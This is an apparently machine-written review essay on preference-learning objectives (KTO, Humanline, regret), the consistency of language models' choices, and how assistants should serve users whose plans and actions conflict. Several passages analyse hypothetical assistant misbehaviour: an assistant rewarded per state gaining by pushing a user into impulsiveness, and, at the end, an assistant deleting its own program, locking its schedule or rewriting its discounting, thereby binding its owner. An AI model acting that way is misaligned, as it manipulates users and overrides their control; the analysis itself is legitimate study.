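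These tests have right answers, so they can't show whether the objective describes how people judge text. The S-curve may help for a reason unrelated to psychology. It is nearly flat at both ends, so KTO largely ignores responses that are already very easy or very hard for the model to learn from, and many of the hard ones may be mislabeled. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) shows that KTO becomes a variant of logistic regression, a standard statistical method, when the model is a simple yes-or-no classifier.

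KTO's lead over DPO was larger when humans judged the responses than when an AI did. This shows that people liked KTO's responses, but not that they judge gains and losses along this curve. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that the value function for money is "almost certainly different" from how people judge text, and they leave finding the right one to future work. KTO's value function has the same general shape as prospect theory's, but so far there is little evidence that it models annotators' preferences.

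### Adding distorted probabilities

*Humanline* restores the probability weighting that KTO omits. It starts from the finding that training on responses the model has just written (online training) usually works better than training on a stored collection (offline training). It proposes that this is because fresh responses are closer to what people think the model might write. The match is still imperfect, because people overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. Nobody can measure what people believe about so many possible responses, so *Humanline* assumes that the distortion has the same shape as it does for monetary outcomes.

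The method makes two changes to an existing objective such as DPO or KTO:

1. Every few steps, it replaces the frozen copy with the previous version of the model, so the standard of comparison moves as the model improves.
2. For each token (a word or part of a word), it limits the ratio of the model's probability to the copy's to between 0.22 and 4.48 before calculating the loss. A token that has become ten times likelier counts as 4.48 times likelier and gives no push to go further.

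The second change provides the link to prospect theory. *Humanline* derives a rule that randomly ignores tokens to imitate the way people distort probabilities. It then proves that clipping, which engineers had introduced to keep training stable and which widely used training algorithms include, is a limiting case of this rule.

On AlpacaEval 2, online training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as offline training. With the two changes, offline training matched online training, and one version ran more than six times faster than its online counterpart. On a mathematics test, a smaller model got 59% of the answers right with either method, although the modified method collected fresh responses 64 times less often. Results were much worse with stored responses that the original model was very unlikely to produce.

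Most of the improvement came from updating the copy, though clipping was needed to close the gap completely. Updating the copy resembles moving a reference point more than distorting a probability, so most of the gain doesn't depend on probability distortion, the new part of the theory. The success in mathematics is also hard to explain by human perception, since whether a sum is correct doesn't depend on how anyone perceives it. *Humanline* acknowledges that prospect theory may not extend to language models. Its results support using the two changes in training, but are much weaker evidence about how people perceive probabilities.

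### Comparisons as judgements of regret

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, question what a comparison measures. Suppose an annotator sees two half-finished solutions to a mathematics problem. Neither has reached an answer, so neither has earned a reward, yet she may prefer the one that looks likely to succeed. Kim and colleagues argue that she imagines how each solution will continue and compares it with the best that was possible. They define the regret of writing step o after text q as

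regret = V*(q) − Q^μ(q, o),

where V*(q) is the value of continuing as well as possible, and Q^μ(q, o) is the value of writing o and then continuing like μ, the model that produced the text. If the best continuation is worth 10 and this one is worth 8, the regret is 2. A step worth 5 where nothing better was possible has a regret of 0, so she would prefer it, although its value is lower.

The probability that a person prefers one step to another follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with minus the regret in place of the reward. Each step still gets a single number, so the method can't represent a cycle of preferences. In the Bonn experiment, by contrast, a person's regret depended on which lottery she had turned down, so her choices could form a cycle.

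With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the regret method won 55% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 after the usual correction for length, compared with 52% for KTO and 33% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark with an AI judge, KTO scored 64% and the regret method 60%. KTO also did better on most of the mathematics tests at that size. The training comparisons were synthetic, and for mathematics they ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones. So the experiments show that the objective is useful, but they don't test whether people judge by regret. Dandekar and colleagues' finding that people's comparisons depend on what they expect a machine to do next is better evidence that people judge this way.

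### Do trained models satisfy the axioms?

We can also ask whether the resulting models make consistent choices, whatever the annotators' preferences are like. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose from menus of investments, such as an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, or 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. Each model had to answer with a single token. For models with public weights, Buchanan and Foster read the strength of preference directly from the scores the model assigned to the possible answers. For the others, they estimated it from repeated choices.

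The models' choices satisfied transitivity and continuity almost perfectly, and the models nearly always preferred an investment with a higher return and no more risk. They did worst on two tests of whether irrelevant details affected their preferences. Moving an investment to a different place in the menu could change how much the model valued it, and adding a clearly inferior third option could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two. The order of preference usually stayed the same, so these effects changed choices mainly when two options were close in value. All twelve models were risk averse, to degrees that varied between developers. Further training could bring one model's risk aversion close to a chosen target.

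The second of those tests concerns the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Buchanan and Foster's menus don't test the independence axiom, because they never mix two options with a third. A model that scored each investment by its average return minus a penalty for variance would rank every investment consistently and still violate that axiom. The models also had to answer in a single token, so they couldn't reason first, as they often do in use.

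Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found much less consistency on different questions. They asked seven open-weight models to compare fifty items at a time in four areas: the populations of American cities, the half-lives of isotopes, the funniness of jokes, and whom to sacrifice to a runaway car. Each model compared every pair in both orders and with four wordings.

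Random errors alone can produce an occasional cycle, so Chawla and colleagues used a test that allows for such errors. If a model has one ranking plus independent noise, and it picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule more often than noise could explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same. Picking A over C only 75% of the time would break the rule without forming a cycle, but some models did form cycles. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

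Chawla and colleagues propose that a model uses different consistent rankings on different occasions, which would produce cycles in the same way as Ann, Ben and Cal's rankings. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single one. For the car dilemmas, describing gpt-oss-20b's choices required the equivalent of about four rankings, while describing Gemma 4 31B's required only one. Gemma's choices about jokes required about three.

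They suggest that the rankings come from the many authors and annotators whose values went into training. This is doubtful as a general explanation, because cities have only one correct order by population, yet it took almost five rankings to describe the answers of one model, OLMo 3 7B. Its rankings may reflect different ways of guessing, and the method was less reliable in simulations with five rankings than with four or fewer. A mixture that fits the choices well therefore doesn't show that each ranking in it represents somebody's values.

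## An assistant whose user plans one thing and does another

Chawla and colleagues explain a language model's contradictory choices by supposing that it uses different rankings on different occasions. Economists have long explained people's contradictions similarly, as a contest between an impulsive self and a reflective one. An assistant for such a person has to serve one self or the other, or compromise between them.

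### A feed that learns from clicks

A video feed that ranks clips by how long people watch them caters to what users do in the moment, even if they had planned to do something else. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare it to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the crisps or was hoping somebody would take the bowl away.

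In their model, the impulsive self reacts only to the current item. With probability p it finds the item tempting, and the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough, which happens with probability 1 − q after each item. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else she could have been doing. On average she watches 1/(1 − q) items that she wants and p/(1 − p) more that she doesn't, so

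- session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p);
- welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Suppose v = 2 and W = 1. Then each item she wants leaves her 1 better off, and each item she doesn't want leaves her 1 worse off.

| Feed | q | p | Items per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More interesting | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| More tempting | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
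| More tempting still | 0.90 | 0.91 | 20 | 0 |

The platform in the model aims only to make its users happy, but it observes only how long their sessions last, so it can't distinguish a more interesting feed from a more tempting one. If temptation is all it can adjust, it will raise p until a visit is worth nothing to the user, and any further increase will make her stop visiting altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users of social media suddenly delete their accounts.

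Temptation isn't always harmful, because tempting items may also be better. If v = 2 + p, her welfare rises from 10 to a peak of about 14.7, where sessions last about 12 items. Some optimization for watching time therefore helps her, but maximizing it lengthens sessions to about 29 items and reduces her welfare to zero.

The model is purely theoretical, and it assumes that the reflective self correctly predicts how long she will stay, so she never visits a feed that would leave her worse off on average. A naive user would keep coming back to such a feed. With v = 2 and p = 0.95, she would watch 29 items and lose 9 on every visit. The grocery deliveries suggested that many people are closer to naive.

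The reflective self's goal is easy to express as a reward, as long as the state records whether she has had enough. The platform's mistake comes before the reward is specified, when it infers what she wants from what she does.

### Retraining the feed by refusing

Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks what it would take for the reflective self to retrain such a feed. In one example, a user wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Her reflective self decides whether to play a suggestion, and her impulsive self decides how long she listens.

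Suppose calm music is worth 10 to the user each time and the singer is worth 8, but she listens to the singer for twice as long. An algorithm that maximizes listening time will suggest the singer unless she refuses the singer more than half the time. Suppose the algorithm starts with the singer because most other users are happy with that suggestion. If she refuses it, she reveals that she is different from them, and the algorithm switches to calm music. She loses 8 now and gains 2 from every later suggestion. If she discounts by γ per suggestion, the later gains add up to 2γ/(1 − γ), which is more than 8 only if γ is above 0.8.

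Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which has to exceed

r(calm)/(r(calm) − r(singer)) = 10/(10 − 8) = 5 suggestions.

If the singer were worth 9.5, the user would have to look 20 suggestions ahead for retraining the algorithm to seem worthwhile. A user with a shorter horizon accepts the singer every time, so the algorithm keeps suggesting the singer even though the user could have retrained it.

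A button that takes a little effort to press and does nothing else would shorten the horizon. Suppose pressing it lowers a user's payoff by 0.5. Users who like the singer have no reason to press it, so pressing it reveals her preference even if she sometimes plays the singer. She still has to refuse slightly more than half the time, or the algorithm would gain by suggesting the singer anyway. Her loss from the first suggestion is now about 4.5 instead of 8, and the horizon falls from 5 to 3.25.

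The user in Shirali's model discounts exponentially, and looking ahead is harder for people with present bias. If she also multiplies later gains by a present-bias factor β of 0.75, she needs a horizon of 6.3 without the button and 4 with it. The model also assumes that users know what each kind of item is worth to them, and that the algorithm has accurate information about how each type of user behaves.

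### Moral judgements that changed within two weeks

Retraining a feed is worthwhile only if the user's considered judgements are stable. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested the stability of such judgements by asking people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In each session, participants judged 60 pairs of hypothetical patients who differed in eight respects, including dependent children, years of life gained, past drinking and time on the waiting list. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with their layout shuffled to make them hard to recognize. The analysis covers 404 people who gave valid answers in three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

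On average, people changed their answers to the repeated pairs between 6% and 20% of the time. They changed them least often when one patient was ahead in seven of the eight respects. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session. A person's models from two sessions tended to agree less when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

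They then compared the 147 people who were steady on both measures with the 153 who were steady on neither. The steady group relied more and more on whatever they thought most important, while the unsteady group kept using many factors and changing how much each one counted. Neural networks trained separately on each person's answers made errors 16 percentage points more often for the unsteady group. For a version of GPT-2 trained on everybody's answers, the difference was 5 points. The individually trained models also made more errors for the unsteady group as the training answers got older, and this was clear for three of the four sessions tested.

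Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes are not just random noise because they were more common in difficult cases and among people who used complicated rules. But noise would produce the same pattern, since random variation most easily reverses close choices. The 6–20% also includes people who gave two different answers within one session. The growing errors are better evidence of real change, because steady noise would make a model equally inaccurate at any later time.

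Even real changes are hard to interpret. Someone who uses a simpler rule in the fifth session may have worked out what matters to her, or she may be tired. Keswani and colleagues think that an AI system should follow changes that come from learning what matters and ignore those that come from fatigue, but that it can't distinguish them by looking at choices alone. The participants were also members of the public making hypothetical decisions, so doctors' choices might be more stable.

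### Whose preference counts

The woman at the gym in the earlier example has a β of 0.75, and a session takes an effort of 16 and brings a benefit of 20 the next day. On Sunday she asks her assistant to book Monday's session, but on Monday she changes her mind and tells it to cancel.

The assistant could follow the plan the woman makes on Sunday, as a resolute agent would. She can then consider both options without the effort being imminent, but it is also easy to be ambitious when she doesn't have to exercise yet. If she discounts hyperbolically, the plan she makes a week ahead may also differ from the one she makes the day before, so the assistant would still have to choose between them.

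An assistant has reason to favor what the user does over what she planned, because when she acts she has the latest information and bears the effort. But an assistant that always did so would follow the same policy as a video feed that serves whatever she chooses to watch in the moment. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that a system that optimizes for a person's current preferences may shift or manipulate them in undesirable ways.

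Economists often use the long-run self as the standard, which means setting β to 1. The session is then worth 4 whichever day it is, so the assistant should encourage her to go. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly count only the reflective self's welfare. This standard treats any extra weight on the present as a mistake, although she may think that discomfort matters more while she is feeling it. The assistant would also need to know her β for exercise, and in the Berkeley experiment, people's β for money barely predicted their β for work. A hyperbolic discounter has no β to set, because her impatience keeps falling as the delay grows.

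Another approach is to count only the choices she makes under good conditions. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe a version by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. An observer discards any choice made when something impaired the person's attention, her use of information or her ability to act on her intentions. The observer then ranks two options only if the remaining choices between them agree. But somebody has to decide what counts as an impairment. In Amsterdam, hungry employees ordered less fruit for the following week than those who had just eaten. Perhaps hunger distorted their judgement, or perhaps the others had forgotten what hunger is like. If the observer keeps both sets of choices, they conflict, so the method gives the assistant no ranking in the cases where it most needs one.

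The assistant could also ask her. Her answer may depend on whether it asks on Sunday or Monday, and on how it words the question. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites research showing that people often form a preference while answering a question about it, so asking can change what they want. The assistant also can't count on her to ask for restraint when she needs it, since the grocery customers who had departed from their orders were the least willing to commit to the next one. But her answer can include reasons, which a record of her choices can't. If she says on Sunday, "Don't let me cancel unless I'm ill", the assistant can allow a cancellation when she is ill and resist one when she isn't, though the two would otherwise look the same.

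### Is there a consistent self to find?

Setting β to 1 and discarding impaired choices both assume that correcting a person's errors would reveal consistent preferences. Infante and colleagues call the imagined owner of these preferences the inner rational agent, and they doubt that such an agent must exist.

They imagine a man called Joe, who chooses whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect attention, information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit is, but these facts may still not settle which is better for him, all things considered. If they don't, he makes no error of reasoning by following his inclination towards whatever is at the front. So even with every mistake removed, Joe's choices could still depend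 on the display.

Infante and colleagues also object to treating the reflective self as the inner rational agent. Psychologists who divide the mind into a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one usually think the automatic system evolved first. The reflective system may therefore have developed to support the automatic one, and we have no particular reason to expect the reflective system to produce complete and consistent preferences by itself.

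*The Econ within or the Econ above* replies that a person's corrected preferences can be the ones she would have if they met the requirements of rationality, such as transitivity, whatever psychological process produced them. This avoids the implausible assumption that there is a rational agent inside her, but there is usually more than one way to make preferences consistent. A person who gives Allais's two answers could change either one, and the woman with the gym session could give up Sunday's plan or Monday's cancellation.

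The objection is strongest when a person's reasons don't settle what to choose, as in SuperReasoner's case. But if a user regrets every evening she spends on the feed, and says so both in the morning and at night, an assistant has good evidence of what she wants, even if she has no perfectly consistent inner self.

### Expected utility as the standard for the assistant

If the user has no complete ranking, the assistant may not need one either. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues against expected utility as the standard for a well-designed machine on several grounds:

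- Rationality doesn't require completeness. An agent with gaps in its preferences can escape a money pump by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down.
- For many utility functions, no computer could find the best choices in a reasonable time.
- Almost any behaviour maximizes some utility function, including doing nothing, so the theory reveals little about what a machine will do.
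- The theory explains how to pursue preferences, but not which preferences are worth having.

The last of these matters most for the woman and her gym session, because the axioms give no reason to favour either Sunday's ranking or Monday's.

An obvious compromise is to give the assistant one reward when she is planning and another when she is acting. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* shows that if the assistant adds up its rewards across both situations, it has an incentive to keep her in whichever one yields more reward. Suppose it can get 10 units of reward an hour by pleasing her when she is impulsive and 3 by helping her when she is reflective. It would then gain 7 units for every hour of reflection it replaced with an hour of impulsiveness.

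The paper's remedy is to make the assistant's preferences incomplete. The assistant would rank all outcomes within a sequence of situations, but would have no preference between sequences. It would try to please her when she was impulsive and help her when she was reflective, without any reliable tendency to push her from one state into the other. Such an assistant would deliberately violate completeness, the first von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom, so no single reward could express its goal. The paper acknowledges that it's unclear how to build such an assistant at scale.

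When a person's own preferences conflict over time, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that the machine follow norms for what a good assistant does. A human secretary, for example, might remind the woman once of what she said on Sunday and then cancel the gym session. This is sensible, but people would still have to agree on the norms, and they may want different ones for gym sessions and for medication.

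### Two goals with different discount rates

A person can also change her mind without having an irrational self, because she may have two perfectly consistent goals that discount the future at different rates. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives an example in which an agent can work or play each day. A day's play is worth 0.5, and the play goal discounts by 0.5 a day. A day's work is worth 0.3, and the work goal discounts by 0.9. The agent adds the two values together:

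| Plan | Play | Work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. Seen from today, tomorrow's play is worth 0.25 and tomorrow's work 0.27. But when tomorrow comes, the agent recalculates and gets 0.5 for play and 0.3 for work, so it plays. It does this every day and ends up following the worst plan in the table.

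Pitis proves that the problem is general. The theorem assumes that preferences under each goal, and under the combination, satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that the agent always ranks future plans the way it will rank them when the time comes. It also assumes that if two plans are equally good by every goal, they are equally good by the combination. An older theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the combined value is a weighted sum of the separate values, plus a constant.

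To see where this leads, take two plans, A and B. Let g₁ be the gap in value between them according to the first goal, and g₂ the gap according to the second. If the same action comes before both plans, the first gap shrinks to γ₁g₁ and the second to γ₂g₂. For the combination to stay consistent, its own gap must shrink by a single factor γ:

w₁γ₁g₁ + w₂γ₂g₂ = γ(w₁g₁ + w₂g₂).

If two plans are equally good for the first goal, then g₁ = 0 and the equation gives γ = γ₂. If two plans are equally good for the second goal, it gives γ = γ₁. Both can be true only if the goals have the same discount rate. So no general rule with fixed weights can combine goals with different discount rates and stay consistent over time, even though a Markov reward can express each goal separately.

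Pitis solves this by letting the weights depend on the past. After each step, the agent multiplies each goal's weight by that goal's discount and carries the result forward. If the agent uses 0.9 as its overall discount, the reward for work stays at 0.3, while the reward for play falls from 0.5 on the first day to 0.28 on the second and 0.15 on the third. The agent plays once and then works, as it planned. The state needs only one extra number for each goal, and in this example a clock is enough because both discounts are constant.

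This makes the agent consistent because the user's first-day preferences determine every later choice. A year later, the reward for an afternoon off would be practically zero, however much the user wanted one. Pitis therefore proposes mixing the carried weights with the user's present weights at every step, so that the influence of old preferences fades. In a variant of the example, the user gradually comes to value playing once every ten days. An agent that puts 0.9 on the carried weights and 0.1 on the present ones plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. Judged by the user's first-day preferences, this plan is worth 3.105, only slightly less than the 3.200 of the best possible plan.

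The theorem also applies to a machine that serves several people. Pitis mentions a household robot whose two owners, Alice and Bob, may well discount at different rates. The robot could procrastinate even if neither owner does.

### Should an assistant discount as people do?

Developers can already use prompts to make a language model more patient, but the model may not match a particular user's patience. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) offered models choices between smaller rewards soon and larger ones later. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose the later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think of the future, but they only partly adapted their choices to people of different identities and places.

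An assistant needs a model of the user's discounting to predict when she will change her plans. Whether the assistant should discount the same way is a separate question. Impatience that falls with delay can be sensible, so the shape of the human curve is not the problem. Suppose an assistant doesn't know whether a project has a 50% or a 90% chance of surviving each day, and thinks both equally likely. The project's chance of lasting one day is 0.70, and of lasting two days 0.53, so the first day removes 30% of the value and the second removes 24% of what remains. If the project survives the first day, the 90% figure becomes more likely, and the assistant now expects to lose 24% on the second day, exactly as it had planned, so it never has a reason to change its mind.

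The problem arises because the discount curve restarts each day. Suppose an assistant discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 and can either tidy its owner's files quickly on Friday, for a reward of 10, or thoroughly by Saturday, for 15. On Monday it values these options at 2 and 2.5, so it plans the thorough job. On Friday it values them at 10 and 7.5, so it does the quick one.

If the hyperbolic assistant is sophisticated, it foresees this on Monday. It would accept a loss of up to 0.5 to remove Friday's choice, perhaps by deleting the program for the quick job or locking its own schedule. If it could rewrite its own discounting, it would have a reason to make Monday's weights for each date permanent, so it might not stay hyperbolic for long. Either change could also bind its owner, who might need her files on Friday and find the quick job no longer available.
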